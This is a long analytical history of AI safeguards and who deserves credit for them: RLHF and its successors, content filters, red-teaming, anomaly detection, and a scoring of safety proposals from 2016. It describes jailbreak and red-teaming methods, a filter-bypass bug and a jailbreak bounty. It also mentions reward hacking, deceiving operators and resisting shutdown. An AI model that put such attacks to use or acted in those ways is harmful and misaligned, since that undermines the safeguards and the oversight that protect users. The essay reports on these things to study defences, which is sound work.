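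Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI posted their paper on language models that same month. They wrote that learning rewards from language would be a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe for real tasks. Their new element was GPT-2, a large general-purpose model that had already learned to write from web pages. Raters chose the best of four continuations, as Lambert and colleagues note. Later OpenAI teams had raters choose between two.

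About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make GPT-2 write more cheerfully or descriptively. Summarising took 60,000, and the results were disappointing because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler's team took the drift penalty from Jaques and cited her 2017 and 2019 papers for it.

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, worked more closely with their raters, used larger models and obtained much better summaries. After training with feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, wrote summaries that beat human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries did so 43% of the time. Stiennon's team described Böhm's work as among the most closely related to theirs.

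The papers on text show a larger academic contribution than the usual history does. Lambert and colleagues call Ziegler's paper the initial work on RLHF for large language models, which is right if the stress is on "large". A year earlier, Kreutzer's group had trained a smaller neural network for text on a learned model of human ratings. But that network could only translate, whereas GPT-2 could attempt almost any writing task, and it was the general-purpose model that made a chatbot possible.

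### Which large model InstructGPT beat

InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. Ouyang and colleagues presented the work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions and called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They were also trying to improve a product. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and they argued that, for those customers, spending on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

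Ngo and Christiano disagreed about how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning, and Ngo cited the InstructGPT paper's best-known result against Christiano. Raters in that paper preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But this GPT-3 had never trained on the contractors' example answers, while InstructGPT had trained on them and gone through RLHF, so the raters' preference for the smaller model reflects the combined effects of both.

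The small InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen set of examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the contractors' answers and compared their other models with it, but they did not claim that the small InstructGPT beat this fine-tuned model.

Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, a less famous result that bears more directly on Ngo's argument. If the steps after supervised fine-tuning had added nothing, the figure would have been about 50%. Together with Stiennon's summaries, this suggests that RLHF added a good deal beyond imitation, so Ngo's conclusion still stands even though the 100-fold figure does not support it.

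The 73% figure does not rule out Christiano's view, because it measures how often raters preferred an answer, not by how much. More or better example answers might also have narrowed the gap. In the discussion below his essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano compared two later OpenAI models, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF, and thought the difference was real but modest. A commenter guessed that RLHF helps more with avoiding bad answers than with improving good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product based largely on its worst behaviour. If so, average preferences understate RLHF's value to OpenAI.

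Ouyang and colleagues had partly anticipated Barnes's objection that the raters who judged InstructGPT were the ones whose preferences it had been trained to satisfy. They hired a separate group who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The new raters came through the same agencies, though, so they may have shared tastes that ordinary users do not have.

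Accounts of the method's origins also became shorter. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had listed academic work on human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, including Akrour's, and Knox's TAMER from 2009. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that researchers had originally developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and cited the 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up. They also credited academic work on text, including that of Jaques and Kreutzer, with influencing OpenAI's earlier language papers. OpenAI announced InstructGPT as an application of "an existing technique". One admirer, in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, then called it the culmination of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021. Akrour and Knox dropped out of the story without anyone having to claim anything false, because each new team mostly cited the work just before its own.

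### Which parts the method needs

A contribution is load-bearing if a later safeguard would have failed, been delayed or taken a materially different form without it. Methods developed after RLHF provide a partial test of whether its parts were load-bearing, because some of them leave out a part and still work.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They began with the score and drift penalty that RLHF uses and worked out which model would do best under them. For that ideal model, an answer's reward equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels. Developers can therefore put this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward:

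$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}, \qquad s = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made A twice as likely as it was at the start and B half as likely, the difference in $s$ is 0.14 and the formula gives a 53% chance that a rater prefers A. When the rater did choose A, training raises that percentage by making A even more likely relative to B. The language model itself replaces the reward model.

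*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, summarizes two methods that remove more. Identity preference optimization, by Mohammad Azar and colleagues, learns from comparisons without assuming that any reward lies behind them. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, which is close to the feedback that TAMER's trainers gave with a button.

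Comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula, the separate reward model and PPO are all replaceable. All these methods still need somebody to judge the answers and a starting model that already writes well. They also limit in some way how far the new model moves from the old one, which makes Jaques's contribution look more important than its place in most histories suggests.

DPO shows that developers can now train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but those parts of RLHF may still have been necessary for DPO's discovery. Rafailov's team derived DPO from the RLHF objective and might not have looked for it if RLHF had not already worked.

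The usual theory behind the reward model may be wrong without much harm to the method. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, used the example of a maze in which a walker loses one point per step. Two stretches with the same number of steps score the same, so the standard formula predicts that people will have no preference between them, but people prefer the one that heads efficiently for the exit. Knox argued that raters judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available, and that RLHF on language models ends up with the same algorithm under either theory because developers treat each answer as a complete task.

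TAMER had also treated the trainer's approval as a judgment of the action itself that already took later consequences into account. In that respect, RLHF for chatbots is closer to TAMER than to Christiano's 2017 agents, which added up predicted rewards over time. Nobody seems to have taken the idea from TAMER, so the similarity doesn't add to Knox's influence.

InstructGPT also depended on access to customers' requests, which a company had and a university group did not, and which neither community usually claims as an invention. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to each of these models nearly 80% of the time, and both did slightly worse than even the supervised model. The academic collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification,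 while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

The drift penalty also did not stop RLHF from making the models worse at some tests of reading and translation. Making the penalty 100 times stronger did not fix this in the smallest model, so OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in, which undid most of the loss. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

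### Making the method a safeguard

InstructGPT offered little protection against misuse. It usually complied when users asked for something harmful, because OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data. When asked to be respectful, it wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. Without such a request it did no better, and when researchers asked for biased text it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse, but left that for later work.

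RLHF makes a model better at whatever the raters reward. To use it as a safeguard, developers also had to decide what the raters should reward and find enough people willing to read harmful text.

Constitutional AI, published by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in December 2022, addressed both needs. They gave a model written principles and had it criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, then trained it on the revisions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied those for helpfulness. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets of comparisons and then used reinforcement learning as before.

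The aim of Constitutional AI was to supervise AI with less human labour as models became more capable, which is an alignment motive. It removed human raters from one part of RLHF but kept the reward model and reinforcement learning, both of which DPO removed.

### What developers use now

Developers now combine these methods. In April 2025, Meta described the training of Llama 4 as light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It trained R1 with rewards from fixed rules wherever a program could check the answer, as in mathematics. For general requests, which a program could not check this way, it used reward models trained to reflect human preferences.

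The companies with the most capable models publish less about their training, though Anthropic still trains Claude towards the values in its constitution. Training on judgements of a model's answers has therefore outlasted the specific method of 2022, although those judgements now often come from another model.

The table applies each community's claim to each step separately. "Alignment" here means the researchers stated an alignment motive or worked on an alignment team, and "academia" means the work came mainly from universities or public research institutes.

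| Step | Early work | "Alignment invented it" | "Academia invented it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a model of a person's approval | TAMER, Texas, 2008–2009 | No | Yes |
| Learn behaviour from comparisons | Paris, Darmstadt and Marburg, Oregon, 2011–2012 | No | Yes |
| Turn comparisons into scores | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | No | Yes, but in statistics |
| Make it work with deep networks at low cost | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Yes | No, though the basic approach was academic |
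| Train a text system on a learned model of human ratings | Kreutzer's group, 2018; Böhm's group and OpenAI, 2019 | No | Yes |
| Penalise drift from the starting model | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | No | Partly, since Google was involved |
| Apply it to a general-purpose language model | OpenAI, 2019–2020 | Yes | No |
| Train a model to follow customers' instructions | OpenAI, 2022 | Yes, with a company's data and money | No |
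| Use AI feedback for harmlessness | Anthropic, 2022 | Yes | No |
| Drop the separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Stanford, 2023 | No | Yes |

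## Content filters, adversarial testing and anomaly detection: what the papers of the time show

Academic researchers seem to have a stronger claim to having invented three other safeguards than to having invented RLHF. Filters that block harmful text resemble older detectors of abusive comments, red-teaming resembles earlier research on fooling image classifiers, and monitoring for unusual behaviour resembles anomaly detection. The papers of the time support parts of these claims, but they also draw on computer security and the moderation of online platforms, which belong to neither community.

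### From abusive comments to weapons questions

Websites had to detect abusive text before chatbots became popular. Jigsaw, a Google unit, offers a service called Perspective that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation assembled a large set of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with personal attacks labeled.

At Facebook's AI lab, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a detector on these comments. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages they considered offensive but the detector passed as safe. They retrained the detector on those messages and repeated the cycle. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each. Their average score was 4.56 in the first round and 1.6 in the third.

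Dinan and colleagues also found that a detector needs the context of the conversation. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself, but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" Giving their best detector the preceding conversation raised its score from 59.0 to 66.4 out of 100. The score combines the share of offensive text a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

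A year later, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), also from Facebook, described using one classifier to check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If it flagged either, the chatbot gave a stock answer or changed the subject. Today's misuse classifiers have much the same layout. Xu and colleagues called a separate classifier "a classic way to ensure safety in dialogue systems" and did not claim to have invented the layout. They also trained a chatbot to produce the safe replies itself, without a filter, which resembles refusal training.

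Two years after that, OpenAI described its own moderation system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared the system with Perspective using a measure that reaches 1 when a filter catches every bad example and flags no good ones. Each system did better on data that matched its own definitions. On hateful text that OpenAI had labelled, its system scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's system 0.93.

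Public datasets, including academic ones, helped OpenAI less than one might expect. The table gives scores on text from OpenAI's users for models that differed only in their training data.

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's users | 0.84 | 0.62 |

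The last model also had the most data, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain such a large jump. Academic datasets often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while OpenAI's users wrote longer and different kinds of text. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI could draw on text from its own users, which universities lacked.

Older research contributed more through its methods. Only about 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm, so labelling prompts at random would have wasted nearly all the effort. They relied partly on a technique that David Lewis and William Gale published in 1994, in which people label the examples for which a model's predictions are least certain. Combined with other ways of choosing examples, this found up to 22 times more of the rare material than random sampling did.

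Markov and colleagues also cited work from the alignment community, Redwood Research's 2022 project on injury descriptions, which Hase thought resembled existing academic research. Although their paper was about moderation, they also gave an alignment motive, suggesting that content classifiers might one day help make very capable AI reliable when the stakes are high.

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a filter that other developers could download. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, called existing moderation tools a reasonable starting point but found them too rigid. Those tools enforced fixed rules and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an AI providing it. Llama Guard is a language model that reads the rules along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. It scored 0.95 on Meta's test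 prompts, compared with 0.76 for OpenAI's service. On OpenAI's test data, Llama Guard scored 0.85 and OpenAI's service scored 0.86.

Anthropic's filters are for rarer and more dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained filters on them. In automated tests with kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, a version of Claude refused more than 95% of attempts with the filters and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

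A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filters practical for wider use. Their new system flagged 0.05% of traffic and used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version of the same design. Much of the reduction came from linear probes, which take a weighted sum of signals that the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier uses about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The paper cites a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, for the probe.

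Cunningham and colleagues also had one filter read each answer together with the question, which roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious failures. Dinan had reported a similar finding about context seven years earlier. But Cunningham and colleagues say they made the change because of weaknesses testers had found in Anthropic's previous filters, so they may well have reached the idea independently.

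These papers show that alignment researchers did not invent content filters. By 2020, Facebook's researchers had used a classifier to check both users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, and they did not consider the idea new. The alignment community has a better claim to credit for filters that withstand determined attackers, because Anthropic's safeguards team did most to show that such filters were possible, although the evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing. The claim that academics invented AI safeguards holds only if "academics" includes mainstream researchers at companies, because Facebook, Google and OpenAI did much of the work.

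### What red-teaming took from research on images

Red-teaming has at least three possible sources. The term comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy, and computer security specialists adopted it for teams that try to break into their own employer's systems. Machine learning researchers were separately studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. A third group began attacking language models directly.

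Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a photograph could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, all at Google, trained classifiers on such altered images so that they would learn to resist them. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT expressed the aim of this training as a formula in 2017:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

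Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change chosen from $S$, the set of changes too small to matter to a person. $L$ measures the model's error, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the model to minimize its error on the changed images.

The formula needs a definition of $S$. This is fairly easy for images, because nobody notices if every pixel becomes slightly brighter. Dinan and colleagues pointed out that language is different, since a small change to a sentence can greatly change its meaning. Adding the word "not" is one example. Nobody has an equally simple definition of a harmless change to a sentence, so Madry's formula did not carry over directly.

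Dinan and colleagues used people to find the failures, and they traced the idea to "Build it, break it, fix it", a secure-programming contest that Andrew Ruef and colleagues described in 2016. Some teams wrote programs and others looked for flaws in them. Allyson Ettinger and colleagues adapted the contest for language research in 2017. By Dinan and colleagues' account, then, the method came to chatbot safety from computer security, not image classification.

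Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers attack a chatbot instead of a detector. The workers tried to provoke it into saying something offensive, and the researchers collected 5,784 of these conversations to train a better classifier. They called the method "bot-adversarial dialogue", but most people would now call it red-teaming.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, one of two better-known papers from 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human attackers with another language model. Their contribution notes describe code that trained the attacking model on a classifier's predicted rewards and penalized it for drifting from its starting point. Both techniques are familiar from RLHF, and Geoffrey Irving, who had built OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models, supervised the research. Automated red-teaming therefore seems to owe more to RLHF than to the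 training of image classifiers.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected 38,961 attacks written by people against models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. The other kinds they tested, including a plain language model and one only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, did not. Anthropic published the attacks, and Meta used the first message of each conversation as training material for Llama Guard, a mainstream safeguard that thus depended on data from an alignment-minded team at another company.

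Some people did move from work on images to work on language. Perez and colleagues thank Jonathan Uesato, who had studied attacks on image classifiers, for helpful conversations. Madry took charge of OpenAI's new Preparedness team in 2023, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on provable defences for image classifiers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Madry's and Kolter's moves came too late to explain the red-teaming papers of 2022, though the two may have influenced later work.

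A few methods also carried over from earlier research, mostly methods of attack. In 2023, Kolter, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated attack on language models that drew on research into adversarial examples, and Sharma and colleagues list it among the attacks their filters should stop. Training a model on the attacks that had fooled it had been the central defence in image research, but it worked less well for Sharma and colleagues. In their early experiments, it did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they built separate filters.

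Image researchers also brought standards for testing a defence, though they had learned much of their caution from computer security. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and others, including Goodfellow and Madry, for the warning that attackers find ways around defences that used to work. They cite it alongside Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, and Carlini took his doctorate in computer security.

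Work on language models took more than vocabulary from research on images, but less than the shared word "adversarial" suggests. The documents support crediting academics with the study of adversarial examples and with part of the way researchers now test defences. Credit for the basic practice of paying people to break a system before criminals do belongs to the security field, which did this earlier than either academics or alignment researchers. Alignment researchers can reasonably claim to have made red-teaming a regular part of developing large language models, and to have automated some of it.

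### Detecting the unfamiliar

Statisticians and engineers had long used anomaly detection before *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, gave deep learning a simple standard method for it. Out-of-distribution examples are ones unlike the training data.

An image classifier gives each possible label a raw score $z$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

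$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest of these probabilities as a measure of familiarity. In an invented example, a classifier is trained to recognize only cats, dogs and horses, and its operator wants to flag any image whose highest probability is below 70%.

| Image | Raw scores for cat, dog, horse | Highest probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cat | 5, 1, 0 | 98% | Passes |
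| A chair | 2, 1.5, 1 | 51% | Flagged |
| A pattern of random noise | 6, 1, 0 | 99% | Passes |

The classifier has no label for a chair, so it spreads its probability across the three animals, and the detector flags the image because no label scores high. The noise image happens to get a high score for "cat", so the detector misses it. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about such overconfidence and said the probability is misleading in isolation. It is still useful for comparing images, because unfamiliar ones tend to get lower values than familiar ones.

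According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their method was still hard to beat five years later. Hendrycks is one of the survey's authors, so he was partly assessing his own work. The survey does acknowledge that research on anomaly detection for deep classifiers predates the term, though it says this earlier work often used poor or proprietary datasets.

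The idea reached an alignment team at Anthropic in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a section on using out-of-distribution detection to reject strange or harmful requests. The researchers used a newer method instead of the highest probability, measuring how far the model's internal signals for a new request lay from its signals for ordinary helpful requests. They reported that this could reject most strange and harmful requests even if the detector had seen few or no harmful examples. Stanislav Fort, who had developed the method with two Google researchers, was by then at Anthropic and helped write the paper.

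Among the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2026, the activation classifier is probably the most similar to an anomaly detector, since it also reads a model's internal signals. But Cunningham and colleagues train their activation classifiers, called probes, on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, because it only measures how unusual something is. A very unusual question, such as one about medieval Icelandic law, may be quite safe, while a dangerous question about chemistry may look much like homework. A company that knows which requests it wants to block has good reason to train on examples of them.

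Researchers have also applied anomaly detection to the reward models in RLHF. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a simple version in which several reward models score the same answer. If three models give scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the answer probably resembles their training data. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, it probably does not, and their average is not very reliable. The publication of this method does not show that any company uses it in a product.

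The documents therefore support academics' claim to have developed out-of-distribution detection, and they show an alignment team borrowing it. They don't show that the technique led to the filters now in use. Companies may use anomaly detectors without describing them, for instance to find new kinds of misuse, but that possibility isn't evidence of influence.

### What citations can and cannot show

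Both citations and missing citations are weak evidence about influence, and the papers on these safeguards show several ways in which they can mislead.

The 2025 paper on Anthropic's filters does not cite Constitutional AI, the earlier method from which the filters take their name. Sharma and colleagues trained the filters from a written constitution a little over two years after Anthropic published that method, and Amanda Askell and Jared Kaplan worked on both projects. Perhaps the connection seemed too obvious to mention, but anyone who relied on the reference list would conclude that the two projects were unrelated.

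Sharma and colleagues also don't cite Dinan, Xu, Goodfellow or Madry. They do cite the papers on OpenAI's moderation system and Llama Guard, both of which cite Dinan. Dinan therefore appears to have had some influence on Anthropic's filters only if indirect citations are counted, and the reference list isn't enough to tell whether she did.

Other citations are courtesies. Markov and colleagues cite Szegedy and Goodfellow when they say it is widely known that machine learning models are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. OpenAI's filter would probably be the same without those two references. Inan and colleagues cite Dinan's 2019 paper for the point that a chatbot may generate inappropriate content, although that paper is mainly about detecting offensive messages that people write.

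A citation can mislead even when it names the expected researcher. When Dinan and colleagues mention adversarial training, they cite "Goodfellow et al., 2014", which is Goodfellow's paper on generating realistic images by setting two networks against each other, not his other famous paper of that year, on adversarial images. Papers also cite the same work for different reasons. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* cites Balaji Lakshminarayanan's 2017 paper on combining several networks for detecting unfamiliar data, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite it because combined classifiers tend to perform better. Classing it as an anomaly detection paper and counting both citations would credit that field with a contribution to Anthropic's filters that Cunningham and colleagues never describe.

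Some omissions are deliberate. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect their system, and OpenAI kept its test set of users' text private for legal and privacy reasons. The public record may therefore be poorest for the safeguards that matter most to attackers.

Reused data is stronger evidence of influence than a citation. Without Anthropic's published attacks, Meta would have needed another source of prompts, although it could probably have found one. Explicit statements of borrowing, such as Dinan's account of the programming contest, are also good evidence.

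### Work that neither community claims

Much of a content filter's quality depends on the kind of work done by trust-and-safety teams at online platforms, who decide what users may post and enforce the rules. Markov and colleagues had to decide, for example, whether quoting a hateful remark to criticise it counts as hateful content. They wrote detailed instructions for the people labelling examples, met regularly to discuss borderline cases, and checked samples of the labels. When the instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own opinions, and the inconsistent labels made the model less reliable.

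Markov and colleagues mention YouTube and Reddit, which already had large moderation systems. The papers don't show how much OpenAI learned from either, and moderators rarely publish research. But the Wikipedia comments that Dinan and Xu started with came partly from Jigsaw, and OpenAI and Meta both measured their filters against Perspective. These links are at least as well documented as the links to academic work on adversarial images.

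Anthropic tested an early version of its filters with a bug bounty, a long-established practice in computer security in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past a model's protections on most questions in a field. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the early filters also refused many harmless requests, which makes a system easier to defend.

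One participant seemed to have succeeded, until Anthropic traced the result to a programming error in the software around the classifier. After the classifier had correctly flagged an answer, the system could still send up to 128 more tokens to the user. Better machine learning would not have fixed that error, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the surrounding infrastructure as well as the classifier.

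Sharma and colleagues also compare their layers of protection to Swiss cheese: each slice has holes, but a stack of slices may have none that go all the way through. They credit the comparison to *Human Error*, a 1990 book by the psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents. So combining several imperfect protections, one of the main ideas behind current safeguards, has a documented source outside both alignment and machine learning.

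The people who did the security and operational work are easier to find in the papers' contribution notes than in the references. The notes for the 2025 filters list the engineers who made the filters work on answers as they appeared on the screen, and the staff who ran the bounty and reviewed its reports. The notes for the 2026 version list the people who monitored the filters on real traffic.

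## What became of the safety proposals made between 2015 and 2017

People argue about who invented RLHF, content filters and red-teaming because all three ended up in products. A history that begins with these successes can't show how often either community backed an idea that failed. One way to correct for this survivorship bias is to take lists of proposals that researchers published before anyone knew the outcome, and find out what happened to every entry.

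In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five ways a learning system might cause an accident, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time (a negative side effect) or disable its vision to avoid seeing messes (reward hacking). People might not have time to inspect its work properly (the problem of scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration) or use harsh factory cleaners in an office (distributional shift).

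Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. They reviewed a good deal of academic work and thought that researchers could discuss AI accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence.

A month later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* set out eight topics for making far more capable systems safe. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. MIRI (2016) committed half its research team to this work for at least a year.

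The academic list comes from Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who presented it in 2016 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) reviewed eight ideas that AI researchers were already pursuing. Four deal with "known unknowns", which a system can represent as uncertain, and four with "unknown unknowns", which its model of the world leaves out. He pointed out that nobody can list everything that must be true for a car to start, including that there is no potato in the tail pipe.

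The academic and alignment lists were partly connected. The Future of Life Institute funded Christiano's work on "Concrete Problems", and its page on *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* records a $200,000 grant for Dietterich. Taylor and colleagues also repeat a story Dietterich told them. A classifier in his laboratory had learned to identify insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it relied on the size of the air bubbles, which varied with the day the slide was made.

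### How to score the proposals

A problem can outlast every proposed solution, so the scores below apply to remedies. There are four possible scores:

- In use: a developer documented the remedy in a safeguard in 2025 or 2026.
- Altered form: a documented safeguard from those years uses the same basic idea, but with a different method or purpose.
- Still researched: researchers have published on the remedy since 2024, but no developer seems to have documented using it.
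- Dropped: there is no documented use and no obvious continuing work on the remedy as first proposed.

An entry that offers several remedies gets the score of its most successful one. A good score means that the remedy resembles something in use today, and is not evidence that the list had any influence. "Borderline" marks entries that another scorer could reasonably move from the first two scores to the last two, or vice versa.

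The five entries in "Concrete Problems" did well.

| Problem | Remedy proposed in 2016 | Recent evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Penalise changes to the environment, or have the agent learn a person's goals by working with them | Berkeley researchers trained an assistant of the second kind in the game Minecraft in 2025 | Still researched (borderline) |
| Reward hacking | Train the reward model in advance, combine several rewards, and eight other ideas | DeepSeek used both fixed rules and trained reward models for R1 | In use |
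| Scalable oversight | Train a model to predict human judgements, and use its predictions where nobody has looked | The reward models for R1 again | In use |
| Safe exploration | Let the agent practise in simulation or within safe limits, and ask a person about risky actions | OpenAI and Anthropic run agents in sandboxes, and Anthropic screens coding agents' actions | Altered form |
| Distributional shift | Train on varied data and test on very different data | OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks from an attacker that it had kept out of the training | Altered form (borderline) |

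MIRI's eight topics did worse.

| Topic | Remedy proposed in 2016 | Recent evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ask a person when the training data leave the answer open | Brad Knox and two colleagues published a way to teach language models to ask clarifying questions in 2025 | Still researched (borderline) |
| Robust human imitation | Train a system on a person's past answers, with a guarantee that it will eventually answer as they would | Meta began Llama 4's final training with example answers, but without a guarantee | Altered form |
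| Informed oversight | Have the system produce a report that helps people judge its action | Developers monitor agents' written reasoning | Altered form |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Define goals by the state of the world, not by what the sensors show | None found | Dropped |
| Conservative concepts | Teach a classifier to leave out odd cases | None found | Dropped |
| Impact measures | Penalise unnecessary side effects | Robotics researchers published on side effects in 2024 | Still researched |
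| Mild optimization | Keep the system from pursuing its goal too hard | Meta's DPO for Llama 4 limited drift from the starting model | Altered form (borderline) |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove a system's reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources | The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a design for agents that would not resist shutdown in 2025 | Still researched (borderline) |

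Dietterich's ideas fell between the two.

| Idea | What it involves | Recent evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimization | Plan for the worst case within set limits | Developers train models on attacks | Altered form |
| Regularization | Penalise extreme or complicated solutions | Limits on drift, as in DPO | In use (borderline) |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Give extra weight to bad outcomes | Researchers published a risk-averse way to fine-tune language models in 2024 | Still researched |
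| Robust inference | Reason in ways that tolerate errors in the model | None found | Dropped |
| A bigger model | Represent more of the world | Companies train on far more data, though mostly to make models more capable | Altered form (borderline) |
| Causal models | Learn what causes what | DeepMind researchers published on causal models in agents in 2024 | Still researched |
| A portfolio of models | Use several methods, so that one can work when another fails | OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers | In use |
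| Detecting surprises | Notice when something doesn't fit the model | A 2025 paper on disagreement among reward models | Still researched (borderline) |

### How many proposals survived

Eleven of the 21 entries, or 52%, have some counterpart in current safeguards. Someone who remembered only those eleven would think that everything their inventors proposed had a counterpart.

People also forget entries for reasons unrelated to success. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) looked back at his address and listed three methods from it: robust optimization, risk-sensitive objectives and anomaly detection. None of them is rated "in use" here, but anomaly detection is his own speciality, which may be why he remembered it.

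The total depends heavily on how one counts.

| Way of counting | Entries with a counterpart today | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All entries as scored | 11 of 21 | 52% |
| Only those scored "in use" | 4 of 21 | 19% |
| Every borderline entry moved down | 7 of 21 | 33% |
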